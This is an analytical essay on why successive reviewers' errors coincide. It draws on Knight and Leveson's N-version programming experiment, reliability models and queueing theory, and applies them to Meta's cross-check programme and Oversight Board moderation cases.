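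This advice assumes that neither type of reviewer is clearly better. Two excellent specialists might share fewer errors than a specialist paired with a weak generalist. The advice also applies only to errors that happen when both reviewers are wrong. If all reviewers must agree before a post is removed, reviewers who find different innocent posts hard will wrongly remove fewer posts, but if they also find different violations hard, together they will miss more violations.

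Very different reviewers can struggle with the same cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) applies Eckhardt and Lee's argument to doctors and AI systems, and cites evidence from breast screening that lesions radiologists find hard to diagnose are also hard for AI.

A small test by Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, found both shared and separate blind spots. Four AI systems each reviewed five short programs five times. Each program broke a specialist convention, and the systems had no specification that stated it. All four missed a violated medical coding rule in all 20 reviews. In another program, which swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft, Google's Gemini found the mistake all five times and the other three systems never did. Repeating the review would not have helped with the coding rule, because all four systems seemed to lack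 knowledge of the rule. The test is weak evidence of how often reviewers share blind spots, because Zietsman planted the mistakes to test his hypothesis and two of the four systems used models from the same developer, Anthropic.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The difficulty argument explains why errors should coincide, but not how often they do. In 1986 Knight and Leveson reported a direct test in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program from a single specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether an anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests. All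 27 then ran on a million further tests, and Knight and Leveson compared the results with those of a trusted 28th program.

Each version was very reliable on its own. Of the 27 versions, 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1%. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been independent. On two tests, eight versions failed at once. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

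Some shared mistakes came from gaps in mathematical understanding. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a straight line. That oversight caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and all 37 were on tests that the first version also failed.

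The shared faults affected versions from both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several of them. The students also gave similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest. These findings fit the difficulty argument, but Knight and Leveson suggested another possible explanation, that testing may catch the slips only one person makes and leave the misconceptions many share. If the same is true of content review, training and audits could reduce reviewers' errors while making the remaining ones more correlated.

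Combining versions still improved reliability on average. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that when every possible trio of the 27 versions voted, the trios were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, though far less reliable than they would have been if the versions had failed independently. Reliability also varied a lot between trios, and some did considerably worse than some single versions. A platform that knew the average benefit of a second reviewer would therefore still not know how much its own second reviewer helped.

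### The dispute that followed

The experiment angered supporters of N-version programming, the practice of running several separately written versions of a program. The best known was Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and three of his former students joined the criticism. Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes Avizienis complaining of a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers". Others thought the versions had been tested too little, and several said that experiments at UCLA had produced different results.

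Knight and Leveson replied that their versions had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They also argued that the main UCLA study had not tested independence. It counted identical faults in the code, but different faults can make two versions fail on the same input. In Knight and Leveson's own experiment, seemingly unrelated faults had caused versions to fail on the same tests.

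Their best evidence was a replication in which a NASA-led team ran 20 versions of another program on 921,000 tests and also found that the versions did not fail independently. One of the critics, John Kelly, was on the team, and according to Knight and Leveson, the developers had used a method close to the one the critics favoured. This makes it difficult to blame the original result on careless students. Butler and Finelli's later NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, also called the independence assumption problematic and argued that no experiment could justify it for systems that must almost never fail.

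Another objection was that simultaneous failures matter only if the versions give the same wrong answer. If three programs produce three different answers, a voting system can at least detect the problem. Knight and Leveson responded that a system that produces no usable answer has failed anyway. The objection is even weaker in content moderation, where a reviewer often has only two possible verdicts. Two reviewers who are both wrong then always agree, and the platform can detect a difference between them only if it also records their reasons.

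The experiment cannot provide an estimate for content review. The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and failed 0.07% of the time on average, while reviewers may err on a tenth of difficult material. Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other programs. Their experiment does show that keeping people apart does not guarantee that their errors are independent, even when they are skilled and the specification is clear. The question may become more practical for programmers again, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that cheap AI-written code has prompted new experiments with many versions of the same program.

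### The beta factor

To use the difficulty formula, a platform would need to know how θ varies, which it can rarely observe directly. Reliability engineers often use a single number instead, the beta factor, which is the probability that, when one component fails, the others also fail because of a common cause. Littlewood cites earlier work that found some data for values between 0.07 and 0.4.

The same work shows that even a moderate beta factor can matter a lot. For example, suppose a system of three components fails if two of them fail, and it may fail at most once in 1,000 demands. Each component could fail 18 times in 1,000 if failures were independent, but only about 5 times in 1,000 with realistic common causes.

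For two reviewers with the same error rate p, a simple version of the model treats a share β of their errors as common and the rest as independent:

probability that both err ≈ βp + (1 − β)²p²

At an error rate of 10%, both reviewers err on about 1.6% of cases if the beta factor is 0.07, and on about 4.4% if it is 0.4. Adding more reviewers can reduce only the independent part of this rate. They will all make the common errors, so the shared error rate never falls below βp.

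In the worked example of the difficulty model, two stages both err on 3.25% of innocent posts, which corresponds to a beta factor of about 0.27. With that factor, the beta model implies that three stages would all err on about 2.8% of innocent posts, but the correct figure is 1.28%. The beta model assumes that when an error has a common cause, every reviewer makes it, whereas in the example each reviewer still has a 60% chance of judging a hard post correctly. The beta model therefore suits a missing instruction that guarantees the same mistake better than it suits a post that is merely confusing.

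Littlewood also doubted that the beta factor stays constant as components improve. Suppose reviewers make errors in 10% of cases, including 2% where they all misread the same rule. If training halves the error rate to 5% by eliminating individual slips but doesn't correct the shared misreading, the beta factor doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. A platform that kept using the old value would overestimate how many errors a second review catches.

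### Swain and Guttmann's five levels

Engineers have a separate method for people who carry out successive tasks. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's 1983 handbook on human error in nuclear power plants defines five levels of dependence between one task and the next. Each level has a formula for the probability that the second person fails after the first has failed. The formulas use N, the probability that the second person would fail without any influence from the first task.

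| Level of dependence | Chance that the second person fails after the first has failed | When N is 10% | Chance that both fail, if each fails 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 10% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 14.5% | 1.45% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 22.9% | 2.29% |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

Each formula is a weighted average of 100% (certain failure) and N, the second person's ordinary chance of failing. The weight on certain failure is one-twentieth under low dependence, one-seventh under moderate dependence and one-half under high dependence, so dependence matters most when errors are rare. If N falls from 10% to 1%, the second person's chance of failing once the first has failed drops only from 22.9% to 15.1% under moderate dependence, and from 55% to 50.5% under high dependence.

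An analyst chooses the level by judgement, based partly on whether the same people perform both tasks and how close together the tasks are. Two analysts who choose adjacent levels can reach different conclusions, since moving from moderate to high more than doubles the chance that both people fail. The levels are therefore more useful for testing how much a conclusion depends on independence than for predicting a platform's error rate. In the worked example, the second stage errs on 32.5% of the posts that the first wrongly flagged, which falls between moderate and high dependence even though the reviewers never communicate. Letting the second reviewer see the first verdict might increase the figure further.

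### Do people relax when another check follows?

Hard cases and common causes of error can lead reviewers to make the same mistakes even when their position in the chain doesn't affect how hard they try. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that an extra check can also change how people behave. He was writing about proposals to put more guards at nuclear facilities after the attacks of September 2001, and he warned that more guards could make a facility less secure. One reason was that each guard might leave the work to the others, which he called social shirking. He also worried that an extra guard could turn out to be a dangerous insider, and that people who felt safer might take greater risks.

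Applied to content review, Sagan's argument is that the first reviewer takes less care because a second will check the post, while the second trusts that the first has already done the hard work. Both reviewers' error rates would rise. If they mainly stopped making the extra effort that hard posts need, difficulty would also vary more between posts, and the reviewers' errors would become more correlated.

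Some evidence supports Sagan's argument. In a 1993 review of 78 studies, the psychologists Steven Karau and Kipling Williams found that people generally put in less effort when they work collectively than when they work alone. Knight and Leveson quote Avizienis, a supporter of N-version programming, as suggesting that developers might save money by combining versions that had not gone through the usual verification testing. They also mention a proposal to buy software by mail order from hobbyists. In both cases, the extra versions were a reason to check each one less, although these were open decisions to accept weaker components and so are not examples of individual shirking.

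One argument against this explanation is that shirking depends on the circumstances. Karau and Williams found that it varied strongly with whether anyone could evaluate each person's contribution. A content reviewer gives a separate verdict that the platform can audit, which should discourage shirking more than a shared group task would. Karau and Williams also found that people's expectations of their colleagues mattered, so a reviewer who distrusts the next stage may not relax at all. Knight and Leveson's students knew that others were writing the same program and that the experiment was about combining versions, yet most of them wrote very reliable programs. But the experiment had no comparison group of students who believed their version would run alone, so we cannot conclude that the students tried as hard as they otherwise would have.

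Less strict reviewing can be a sensible response to a later check rather than shirking, as in Sah and Stiglitz's model of hierarchies.

The more correlated two reviewers' errors are, the less the reviewers have to relax before the benefit of having a second one disappears. Suppose one reviewer working alone would wrongly remove 10% of innocent posts, and a platform instead uses two reviewers and removes a post only if both agree. If both relax equally and their errors are independent, each would have to err on about 32% of innocent posts before the pair made as many wrongful removals as the single reviewer. That threshold falls to about 27% under Swain and Guttmann's moderate dependence and 17% under high dependence. A platform could measure the relaxation by telling a random half of its reviewers that a second review will follow, then comparing the two halves' error rates on posts that already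 have a reference verdict.

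## What happens when a review chain has more cases than reviewers?

The calculations so far assumed that a reviewer looks at every post that reaches a stage. Large platforms cannot guarantee that. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites 2023 figures of about 60 billion Facebook posts a month and 15,000 reviewers, or about 4 million posts per reviewer. Software selects posts for review, but it can still select more than reviewers have time to check. The default outcome for unreviewed posts then partly determines which errors the chain makes.

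Meta's cross-check programme is an unusually well-documented example, because the Oversight Board obtained figures on both its waiting times and its verdicts. In 2021 and 2022 the programme had two routes, which used the same reviewers but treated unreviewed posts in opposite ways.

### Five reviews for listed accounts

The older route, which Meta called Early Response Secondary Review, covers accounts on lists that Meta keeps, such as those of politicians, news publishers, celebrities and major advertisers. The lists included about 660,000 users and other entities in October 2021, according to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*. Until September 2020, most Meta employees could add an account to the lists.

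A listed account's post could go through up to five reviews before Meta acted against it:

1. Software or a human reviewer identifies the post as a violation.
2. A regional team of employees and contractors, who know the local language and context, reviews the post. This team can clear it but cannot remove it.
3. The Early Response Team reviews it. This team can apply the rules that Meta reserves for specialists, as well as exceptions such as newsworthiness, and it is the first that can order a removal.
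4. In difficult cases, the Early Response Team reviews the post again with subject matter experts and the policy, communications and legal teams.
5. On rare occasions, Meta's senior leaders decide.

The list route has at least three stages. If any reviewer finds no violation, the process ends and the post stays up, so removal requires a unanimous decision. The Early Response Team had no language or regional expertise, so it relied on the regional team for translations and context. A mistranslation by the regional team could mislead both teams.

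Meta aimed for the regional review to take between 12 and 120 hours, depending on the severity of the suspected violation, but the mean time to a final decision was more than five days. The mean was about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for Afghanistan and Syria, and one post waited 222 days. Users could like and share the post throughout the wait.

Posts that break a rule also tend to wait longer than posts that don't, because a reviewer at any stage can clear a post, but Meta can remove it only after it has passed through every queue. If the regional team and the Early Response Team each take three days, and the regional team clears half of the posts, the mean time to a decision is 4.5 days, but every removal takes six. The averages Meta gave the Board therefore probably understate how long violations stayed up.

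Meta said that the posts with the longest waits were those it considered least severe, but one well-known case does not fit that description. According to press reports that the Oversight Board cites, the footballer Neymar posted a video containing intimate images of another person without consent, and it stayed up for more than a day and drew 56 million views. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog.

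On the list route, cross-check reviewers cleared between 30% and 90% of the posts that the first assessment had found violating, depending on the period. When the overturn rate was 90%, the reviewers were mostly preventing wrongful removals, but when it was 30%, most of the posts that stayed up during the wait were violations, at least in the reviewers' judgement.

### Posts that an algorithm picks for review

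Meta added General Secondary Review in 2021 and extended it to all users in early 2022. When Meta identifies a post as a violation, an algorithm called the cross-check ranker scores it on five factors: how sensitive the topic is, how severe the penalty would be, how likely the first assessment is to be wrong, how many people the post will probably reach, and how sensitive the account is. If the score is high enough, Meta suspends the penalty and queues the post for human review.

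Posts from the ranking route went to the same regional teams that reviewed posts from the list route. Meta had promised every listed account a review, so the teams reviewed those accounts' posts first and used any remaining time for the ranking route. Meta sometimes sent posts from the ranking route to outsourced reviewers instead. A regional reviewer's decision on these posts was usually final, and the Early Response Team looked at them only if it had spare time.

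If nobody reviewed a post within two to four days, Meta took it out of the queue and applied the original penalty. Meanwhile, the ranker kept adding new posts, some with a higher priority than those already waiting.

When people did review posts on this route, they usually cleared them. The overturn rate was about 80% in February 2022 and about 70% from March to May. The Oversight Board concluded that Meta was very likely penalising a significant number of posts that broke no rules when they timed out, but it gave no figure. Multiplying the number of time-outs by the overturn rate would not give a reliable one, because the ranker prioritised posts that were likely to be mistakes, and those at the back of the queue may have included a higher share of real violations. Overturn rates are also an imperfect measure of error, since the later reviewer can be wrong.

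### One shortage, two kinds of error

Both routes were short of reviewers, but an unreviewed post stayed up on the list route and eventually got the penalty on the ranking route. To see how much this matters, suppose Meta flags 100 posts and reviewers reach 60 in time. Suppose also that reviewers never make mistakes and the 40 unreviewed posts are similar to the rest.

| Share of flagged posts that break no rule | Violations left up, if unreviewed posts stay up | Innocent posts penalised, if unreviewed posts get the penalty |
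|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28 | 12 |
| 75% | 10 | 30 |
| 90% | 4 | 36 |

The top and bottom rows match the extremes of the overturn rate on the list route, and the middle row matches the ranking route. If a missed violation and a wrongful penalty are equally harmful, a platform should leave unreviewed posts up whenever more than half of them are innocent. On the ranking route, penalising unreviewed posts makes sense only if a missed violation is at least three times as harmful as a wrongful penalty. The time-out rule is therefore hard to reconcile with Meta's stated preference for under-enforcing its rules on cross-checked content.

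The rule did not protect users from violations very well either. A post that broke a rule stayed up for two to four days before the penalty applied, and Meta told the Board that posts get most of their views soon after they go up.

Because the two routes shared staff, protecting listed accounts took some review time away from everyone else. When a regional team spent an extra hour on a celebrity's post, it had an hour less for the ranking route, where an ordinary user's post might be about to time out. The effect was also uneven across countries. The United States and Canada accounted for 9% of Facebook's monthly users but 42% of the content reviewed on the list route.

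### Why waits grow so quickly

The length of a queue depends mainly on utilisation, the share of the reviewers' working time that incoming cases require. In the simplest textbook model, one reviewer takes cases in order of arrival, and both the gaps between arrivals and the review times vary at random. If utilisation is ρ:

average wait = average review time × ρ / (1 − ρ)

With reviews that take two minutes on average, the wait is two minutes at 50% utilisation, eight minutes at 80%, 38 minutes at 95% and more than three hours at 99%. Cases arrive in bursts, and a reviewer who is almost always busy has little free time to catch up after a burst.

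Extra review stages keep reviewers busier unless the platform also adds staff. If a team is busy 60% of the time and the platform starts requiring a second review by the same team for half of all cases, the team will be busy 90% of the time, and the average wait before each review will be six times as long. Adding a stage to reduce mistakes can therefore create a backlog that causes new mistakes.

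Waits of several days are more likely to have occurred because more work was arriving than the teams could do than because of random bursts alone. If reviews take two minutes, utilisation would have to be above 99.9% for random bursts to produce an average wait of five days, though reviews of sensitive posts surely take longer. The Oversight Board found that the volume of posts eligible for cross-check persistently exceeded the capacity Meta had assigned to it. Meta replied that it had never intended to run a constant backlog.

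When utilisation exceeds 100%, the formula no longer applies because the queue keeps growing. If 1,000 posts arrive each day and reviewers can handle 950, the backlog grows by 50 posts a day. After 100 days it contains 5,000 posts, and a new arrival waits more than five days. A 5% shortage of review capacity therefore produces delays like those on the list route within a few months.

A time-out eventually stops the queue from growing. With a three-day limit, about 50 posts a day in this example would time out without review. If reviewers worked in order of arrival, the other 950 would each wait almost three days. If they took the most urgent posts first, most would get a quick review and the least urgent would get none. The order affects which posts go unreviewed, but not how many. Without a time-out, the least urgent posts keep waiting, which could explain how a post on the list route waited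 222 days.

A long delay can make a correct removal almost as ineffective as a missed violation, because a removal prevents only the views that would have come later. If the number of people who view a post halves every day, removing it after 12 hours prevents 71% of the views, removing it after five days prevents 3%, and removing it after 12 days prevents almost none. A platform that counts only verdicts would record all three removals as correct.

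### Which cases should wait for a person?

In Lykouris and Weng's mathematical model of this problem, software can distinguish posts only by type, such as a text or a video with certain features. Posts of the same type can be harmful or harmless, and only a human review reveals which. The software decides whether a new post stays up for now, whether it joins the queue for human review, and which waiting post the next free reviewer will see.

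A wrong decision does the same amount of harm in each period until a reviewer corrects it or people stop viewing the post. For posts of type k, let ℓ be the number of periods for which people view them, and let r be the expected harm per period under the better default, either leaving the post up or removing it. The expected total harm from a post is r × d if a reviewer reaches it after d periods, while people are still viewing it, and r × ℓ if the review comes later or never.

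Lykouris and Weng first show that two simple policies do badly. In their example, one post arrives in every period and the only reviewer finishes half a review per period on average. An ideal system with no waiting would review half of the posts and lose r × ℓ / 2 per period. If software decides everything, the loss is twice that. If every post joins the queue, the loss is at least two-thirds of r × ℓ, because the queue keeps growing and the reviewer eventually spends time on posts that nobody views any more.

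Their alternative, which they call BACID, compares the benefit of a review with the current length of the queue. A post joins only if:

β × r × ℓ ≥ number of posts of the same type already waiting

β is a fixed weight equal to 1 divided by the square root of the number of types times the longest viewing period. As the queue grows, a post needs a higher expected cost to join it. When a reviewer becomes free, the software picks a post from the type with the largest queue, after adjusting for how quickly people can review each type.

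One of their simulations has two types of post, both with a viewing period of 500. About 84% of the first type are harmless, so the default is seldom wrong, while the second type is split almost evenly between harmful and harmless. With these figures, the rule lets a post of the first type join the queue only if no more than one is already waiting, but lets a post of the second type join behind as many as five. The simulation never had enough reviewers, and for a fifth of the time it had far fewer than usual. Losses under BACID still stayed close to those of an ideal system with the same staff but no waiting. Five other policies did much worse, including one that considered arrival rates and staffing but not the actual queue.

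Lykouris and Weng also proved that the extra loss under BACID grows no faster than the square root of the longest viewing period. Under the two simple policies, the loss can grow in direct proportion to that period. They showed that no rule in a broad class of fixed rules can achieve slower growth than the square root.

Cross-check's list route accepted every post from a listed account, however long the queue was. Its ranking route accepted posts that it would later drop, and a violating post that timed out came down two to four days late. Under BACID, the software would have kept many of these posts out of the queue and settled them at once under the better default.

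A backlog can also make the software less accurate, because platforms train it on reviewers' verdicts. Lykouris and Weng give an example in which text posts fill the queue before any videos arrive, and 95% of the videos are harmful. A version of BACID that has to learn how harmful each type is keeps sending reviewers to the longer text queue. Reviewers never see a video, so the software never learns that most videos are harmful and leaves them all up. To fix this, Lykouris and Weng reserve a separate place for one post at a time from any type whose harmfulness is still uncertain, and reviewers take that post first. This uses some review capacity on posts that might not otherwise merit it, but the verdicts improve later decisions.

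The model assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, so all its errors come from cases they reach late or not at all. In a real chain, queuing a case for review is worth less, because the reviewer may be wrong. The model also assumes that a post's harm is spread evenly over its viewing period. If most of the views come in the first hours, a long wait reduces a review's value more than the model implies.

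### A report that closed itself

A default outcome can decide a case at several stages in a row. The Oversight Board's *New Decision Addresses Meta’s Rules on Non-Consensual Deepfake Intimate Images* describes a case about an explicit AI-generated image of a woman who resembled an Indian public figure. A user reported the image to Meta as pornography. Nobody reviewed the report within 48 hours, so Meta's system closed it automatically. The user appealed, and the system automatically closed the appeal too. The user then appealed to the Board, and Meta reconsidered the post only after the Board selected the case.

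On 25 July 2024, the Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up the image in the Indian case, according to Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024). Meta had left it up without a human verdict on either the report or the appeal. In a companion case, the Board upheld the removal of an AI-generated nude image of an American public figure.

The user nominally had two chances of a review inside Meta, but the second adds little if a shortage of reviewers affects both. Suppose reviewers handle every case in half of all weeks but leave 60% unreviewed in the other half, for an average of 30%. A report and the appeal against its closure would then both go unreviewed 9% of the time if they always arrived in unrelated weeks, but 18% of the time if they arrived in the same week. Like hard posts, busy weeks can therefore make stages fail together, even if every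 reviewer's judgement is perfect.

Closing an appeal without review leaves the original decision in place, so a single rule about unreviewed appeals can produce both missed violations and wrongful removals, depending on who appeals. If the person who reported a violation appeals, the violation stays up, and if someone appeals Meta's removal of their innocent post, the post stays down.

### Fewer reviewers and shorter deadlines

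Meta has since reduced both the number of content reviewers and the number of cases it sends them. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March that the company would soon rely less on outside moderation firms. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that large language models had already replaced half of all human review requests. By November, anonymous employees had told The Guardian that some moderation teams had shrunk to a half or a third of their former size, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026).

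Waits can grow even if cases and staff fall by the same proportion, because AI systems are likely to take the easy cases first, and those are the quickest for people to review. Suppose half of the cases take 30 seconds and the other half take two minutes, and a team is busy 80% of the time. If AI takes over all the short cases, the team loses half of its cases but only a fifth of its work. If the platform then halves the team, the remaining cases need 128% of the team's time, and a backlog grows. Even if all cases took equally long, a smaller team would handle bursts of cases less well.

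Meta has not published waiting times that would show whether this has happened. The employees said it had become much harder for users to reach anyone who could reverse a removal, while Meta said users can still appeal. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, documented 657 incidents in the first half of 2026, 514 of them on Meta's platforms. According to Infobae, the group recorded a response in only 98 of the 296 cases where someone reported an appeal. This is not a reliable response rate, because the group records only the incidents it learns about and may have missed some replies. It is also not known whether a person wrote the replies that users received.

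Governments have shortened the time that platforms have to act on some AI-generated images. The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, gives platforms 48 hours from a valid request by the person depicted or their representative to remove an intimate image published without consent. It covers realistic AI-generated images as well as real ones, and platforms had until May 2026 to set up a process for requests. Under India's amended rules for online intermediaries, in force since February 2026, platforms have three hours to comply with a removal order from a court or the government, down from 36. For complaints about nude or sexual images of a person, including artificially altered ones, the limit fell from 24 hours to two.

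A shorter deadline can require far more spare capacity. Suppose one reviewer handles complaints that take half an hour on average and is busy 95% of the time. In the simple queue model, 99% of complaints get a verdict within 48 hours and 91% within 24 hours, but only 18% within two hours. To decide 99% of them within two hours, the reviewer would have to work more than twice as fast and would be idle more than half the time. A large team needs proportionally less spare capacity than one person, but still needs more for a two-hour limit than for a 24-hour one.

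Legal deadlines can also make removal the default when reports go unreviewed. In the Indian public figure's case, the report closed after 48 hours without a review and the image stayed up. Under the Take It Down Act, a platform breaks the law if it doesn't remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request. (The Act might not have helped in that case even if it had applied, because the report came from someone described only as "a user", who may not have been entitled to make a valid request.) The Act also protects platforms from liability for removing a lawful image in good faith. A platform short of reviewers therefore has good reason to remove images before reviewing them.

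A platform can meet the deadline however long its queue is by hiding an image as soon as a complaint arrives and reviewing it afterwards. The Oversight Board recommended something similar for cross-check, asking Meta to remove or hide posts with severe violations while further review continued. But hiding images before review lets anyone who files a false complaint keep a lawful image offline until a reviewer gets to it, so the backlog still causes errors, now as wrongful removals.

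## How do shared staff, instructions and language gaps carry a mistake through every stage?

A single defect can make several review stages fail together, which is called a shared cause of failure. The defect may be in the instructions or software, which people at different stages usually share, or in the training that many of them have had. When few reviewers read a post's language, the stages may also depend on the same handful of colleagues or the same translation tool. Hiring more reviewers shortens the queue but doesn't correct a mistake that all of them would make.

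The best-documented examples come from the Oversight Board, which can ask Meta what its reviewers knew and did. Users normally go to the Board only after appealing to Meta, so the Board mostly sees mistakes that Meta did not correct on appeal. Its decisions are useful for understanding how shared failures happen, but unreliable for estimating how common they are.

### Instructions and tools

In January 2021 an Instagram user in the United States posted a picture of Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), whom Turkey has held in an island prison since 1999. The caption called for a discussion of his solitary confinement. Instagram's owner, Facebook (now Meta), banned support for people it listed as dangerous, including Öcalan. According to the Oversight Board's 2021 decision *Öcalan’s isolation*, software flagged the post, a moderator removed it as a call to support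 Öcalan and the PKK, and a second moderator agreed on appeal.

In 2017, partly because of international concern about Öcalan, Meta wrote an exception that let users discuss the prison conditions of people on the list. Neither moderator applied it. Nobody had transferred the exception when Meta moved to a new review system in 2018, though a copy remained in a training annex, where it was hard to find. Meta had not shared it within its policy team either, so escalating the post to the people who set the rules might not have helped. The company rediscovered the exception only when it had to explain the removal to the Board, and then restored the post.

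A lost exception is hard to notice because it barely changes the error rate of a single stage. In the earlier example with independent errors, a chain of three stages that all had to agree on a removal wrongly removed 98 of 98,000 innocent posts. Suppose 490 of those innocent posts depend on a lost exception, and every reviewer votes to remove them. The first stage's error rate rises only from 10% to 10.45%, but the chain now wrongly removes about 588 posts, six times as many as before. A fourth stage would reduce the total only to about 500, because its reviewers would also vote to remove the same 490 posts.

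Meta told the Board that counting the posts it had removed in this way was not technically feasible, and that it did not collect error rates for individual rules within the policy or for internal exceptions. Quality checks against the current instructions would have confirmed the removals as correct. Users could not point out the mistake because Meta had never published the exception. The Board also worried about software trained on the moderators' verdicts, and asked Meta to exclude these errors from its training data where necessary.

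Besides lacking the text of the exception, the two moderators may have misread the general rule in the same way. The Board thought the post did not count as support even under that rule, because the user had only encouraged people to discuss Öcalan's confinement. If the Board was right, a careful moderator could have cleared the post without the exception. Restoring the exception would correct the misreading only for posts about prison conditions.

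Software can copy a single mistake to many posts. Meta stores images in databases called Media Matching Service banks and converts each image into a string of data called a hash. When someone posts a matching image, the software can remove the post without a new human decision. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes how a reviewer mistakenly added a cartoon to a bank for criminal organisations. The cartoon was in the style of Colombia's police crest and showed officers beating a person on the ground. In January 2022 the software removed a copy that a user had posted 16 months earlier and that only three people had viewed.

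Meta told the Board that two reviewers must agree before an image enters a bank of this kind. If the process worked as Meta described, two people made the same mistake about the cartoon. Users appealed 215 of the removals, and the reviewers who handled those appeals reversed 210 of them (98%).

The appeal reviewers therefore judged well, but errors continued because they could restore only one post at a time while the image stayed in the bank. The successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, yet a month later nobody had taken the cartoon out. Meta did so only after the Board took up the case, when it also reversed the remaining removals.

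The user who went to the Board was presumably among the five whose appeals failed. Meta upheld the removal but now said that the cartoon broke its rule on violence and incitement, not its rule on dangerous organisations. A platform that counts only outcomes would record this as agreement. But the change of rule was a sign that the first decision was unsound, and Meta could have reviewed the case again because of it.

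A bank can leave the average error rate unchanged but make a single mistake affect many more posts. Suppose pairs of reviewers wrongly agree to remove 1% of innocent images. If a different pair judges each copy of an image, about 1% of the copies come down. With a bank, one pair decides for all the copies, so there is a 1% chance that every copy comes down. If the image is popular, that mistake can affect thousands of people. Meta barred the Board from publishing the number of cartoons removed. According to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, the company later began testing a "hygiene sweep" that uses appeals to find patterns in wrongful removals.

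Instructions also determine who may apply a rule. Ordinary reviewers could not apply the fake-persona rule to the fabricated Ronaldo Nazário video, so their missed-violation rate under that rule was 100%, and adding more reviewers would not have lowered it. They may have been able to remove the post under Meta's spam rule, which it broke by linking to a different game, but they would have had to follow the link to discover that.

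The post with the video had also run as an advert, which Meta disabled for breaking its advertising rules. The Oversight Board found that this correct decision, like the one on the cartoon, had no effect elsewhere. It did not trigger any review of the post itself, which stayed up. The Board then searched Meta's advert library for "Plinko app", after the game in the video, and found more than 3,900 active adverts. Several had similar AI-generated endorsements, so advertising review was not reliable either.

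Meta lets only specialists enforce the rule, partly to avoid removing genuine endorsements. The Oversight Board replied that real celebrities probably have other protection, such as cross-check, and that Meta was likely leaving up a large amount of fraud to avoid a small number of mistakes. In August 2025 Meta told the Board that it still enforced the rule only when cases were escalated, but that it was assessing broader enforcement and working on tools for human reviewers, including face matching.

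### Contractors, training and quality targets

Reviewers can learn to misread even complete instructions in the same way. Meta uses thousands of contract workers to review content, according to Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators*. If the same contractor handles both first reviews and appeals, its trainers may teach both groups from the same examples. A misleading example can then affect both the first decision and the appeal.

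Quality targets can spread a misreading further. Suppose a contractor has to match a platform's auditors on 95% of decisions. Its managers have good reason to teach reviewers to predict the auditors' decisions, which eliminates many careless errors. But if the auditors misunderstand an exception, a reviewer who applies it correctly loses marks and soon learns the wrong reading. Measured accuracy improves while the reviewers' remaining mistakes become more alike. Speed targets can have a similar effect, because rushed reviewers are likely to skip the same things, such as a long caption.

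Platforms also move reviewers to busy queues. This shortens waits, but people who spend the morning on first reviews bring the same habits to appeals in the afternoon. In a small team, the software may assign someone an appeal against their own decision unless the platform prevents it.

In an invented example, a platform splits its posts equally between two review sites. At one site, poor training leads reviewers to reject 60% of innocent posts that quote hate speech to criticise it. At the other, reviewers reject 10% of them. If each site handles its own appeals, the first reviewer and the appeal reviewer both err on 18.5% of these posts. Sending every appeal to the other site lowers that figure to 6%. This cuts the wrongful removals that survive an appeal by about two-thirds, although no reviewer has become more accurate.

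In the Oversight Board's 2021 case *Wampum belt*, an Indigenous North American artist had posted a picture of a wampum belt, a traditional work made of woven shells. The work, titled "Kill the Indian/ Save the Man", was made after the discovery of unmarked graves at a former residential school for Indigenous children in Canada. The title quoted the slogan behind such schools, and the caption said that the artist's only purpose was to raise awareness. Meta's rules allow people to quote hate speech for that purpose, but software flagged the post and a reviewer in the Asia-Pacific region removed it as hate speech. A second reviewer in the same region upheld the removal on appeal.

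At the time of the artist's appeal, Meta did not tell reviewers that a user had contested an earlier decision or what that decision was, because it believed knowing this would bias them. The second reviewer therefore cannot have copied the first, but still made the same error.

The Board and Meta disagreed about the cause. The Board thought it conceivable that reviewers in Asia-Pacific had less experience with the oppression of Indigenous peoples in North America. Meta said reviewers did not need to know this history because the caption stated the artist's purpose. If Meta is right, a reviewer in Canada who skimmed the caption would have made the same mistake. The Board also faulted Meta's internal guidance, which told moderators to remove hate speech when the user's intent was unclear but gave them little help in recognising criticism of hate speech.

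Meta could not explain why the error happened twice, because moderators did not record their reasons. It also could not say whether reviewers were less accurate on posts from other regions. The error may also have been repeated by chance, since even reviewers whose errors are independent will sometimes wrongly find that the same post breaks the rules. People whose posts are wrongly judged this way have good reason to appeal to the Board, so one repeated error among its cases is only weak evidence of a shared cause.

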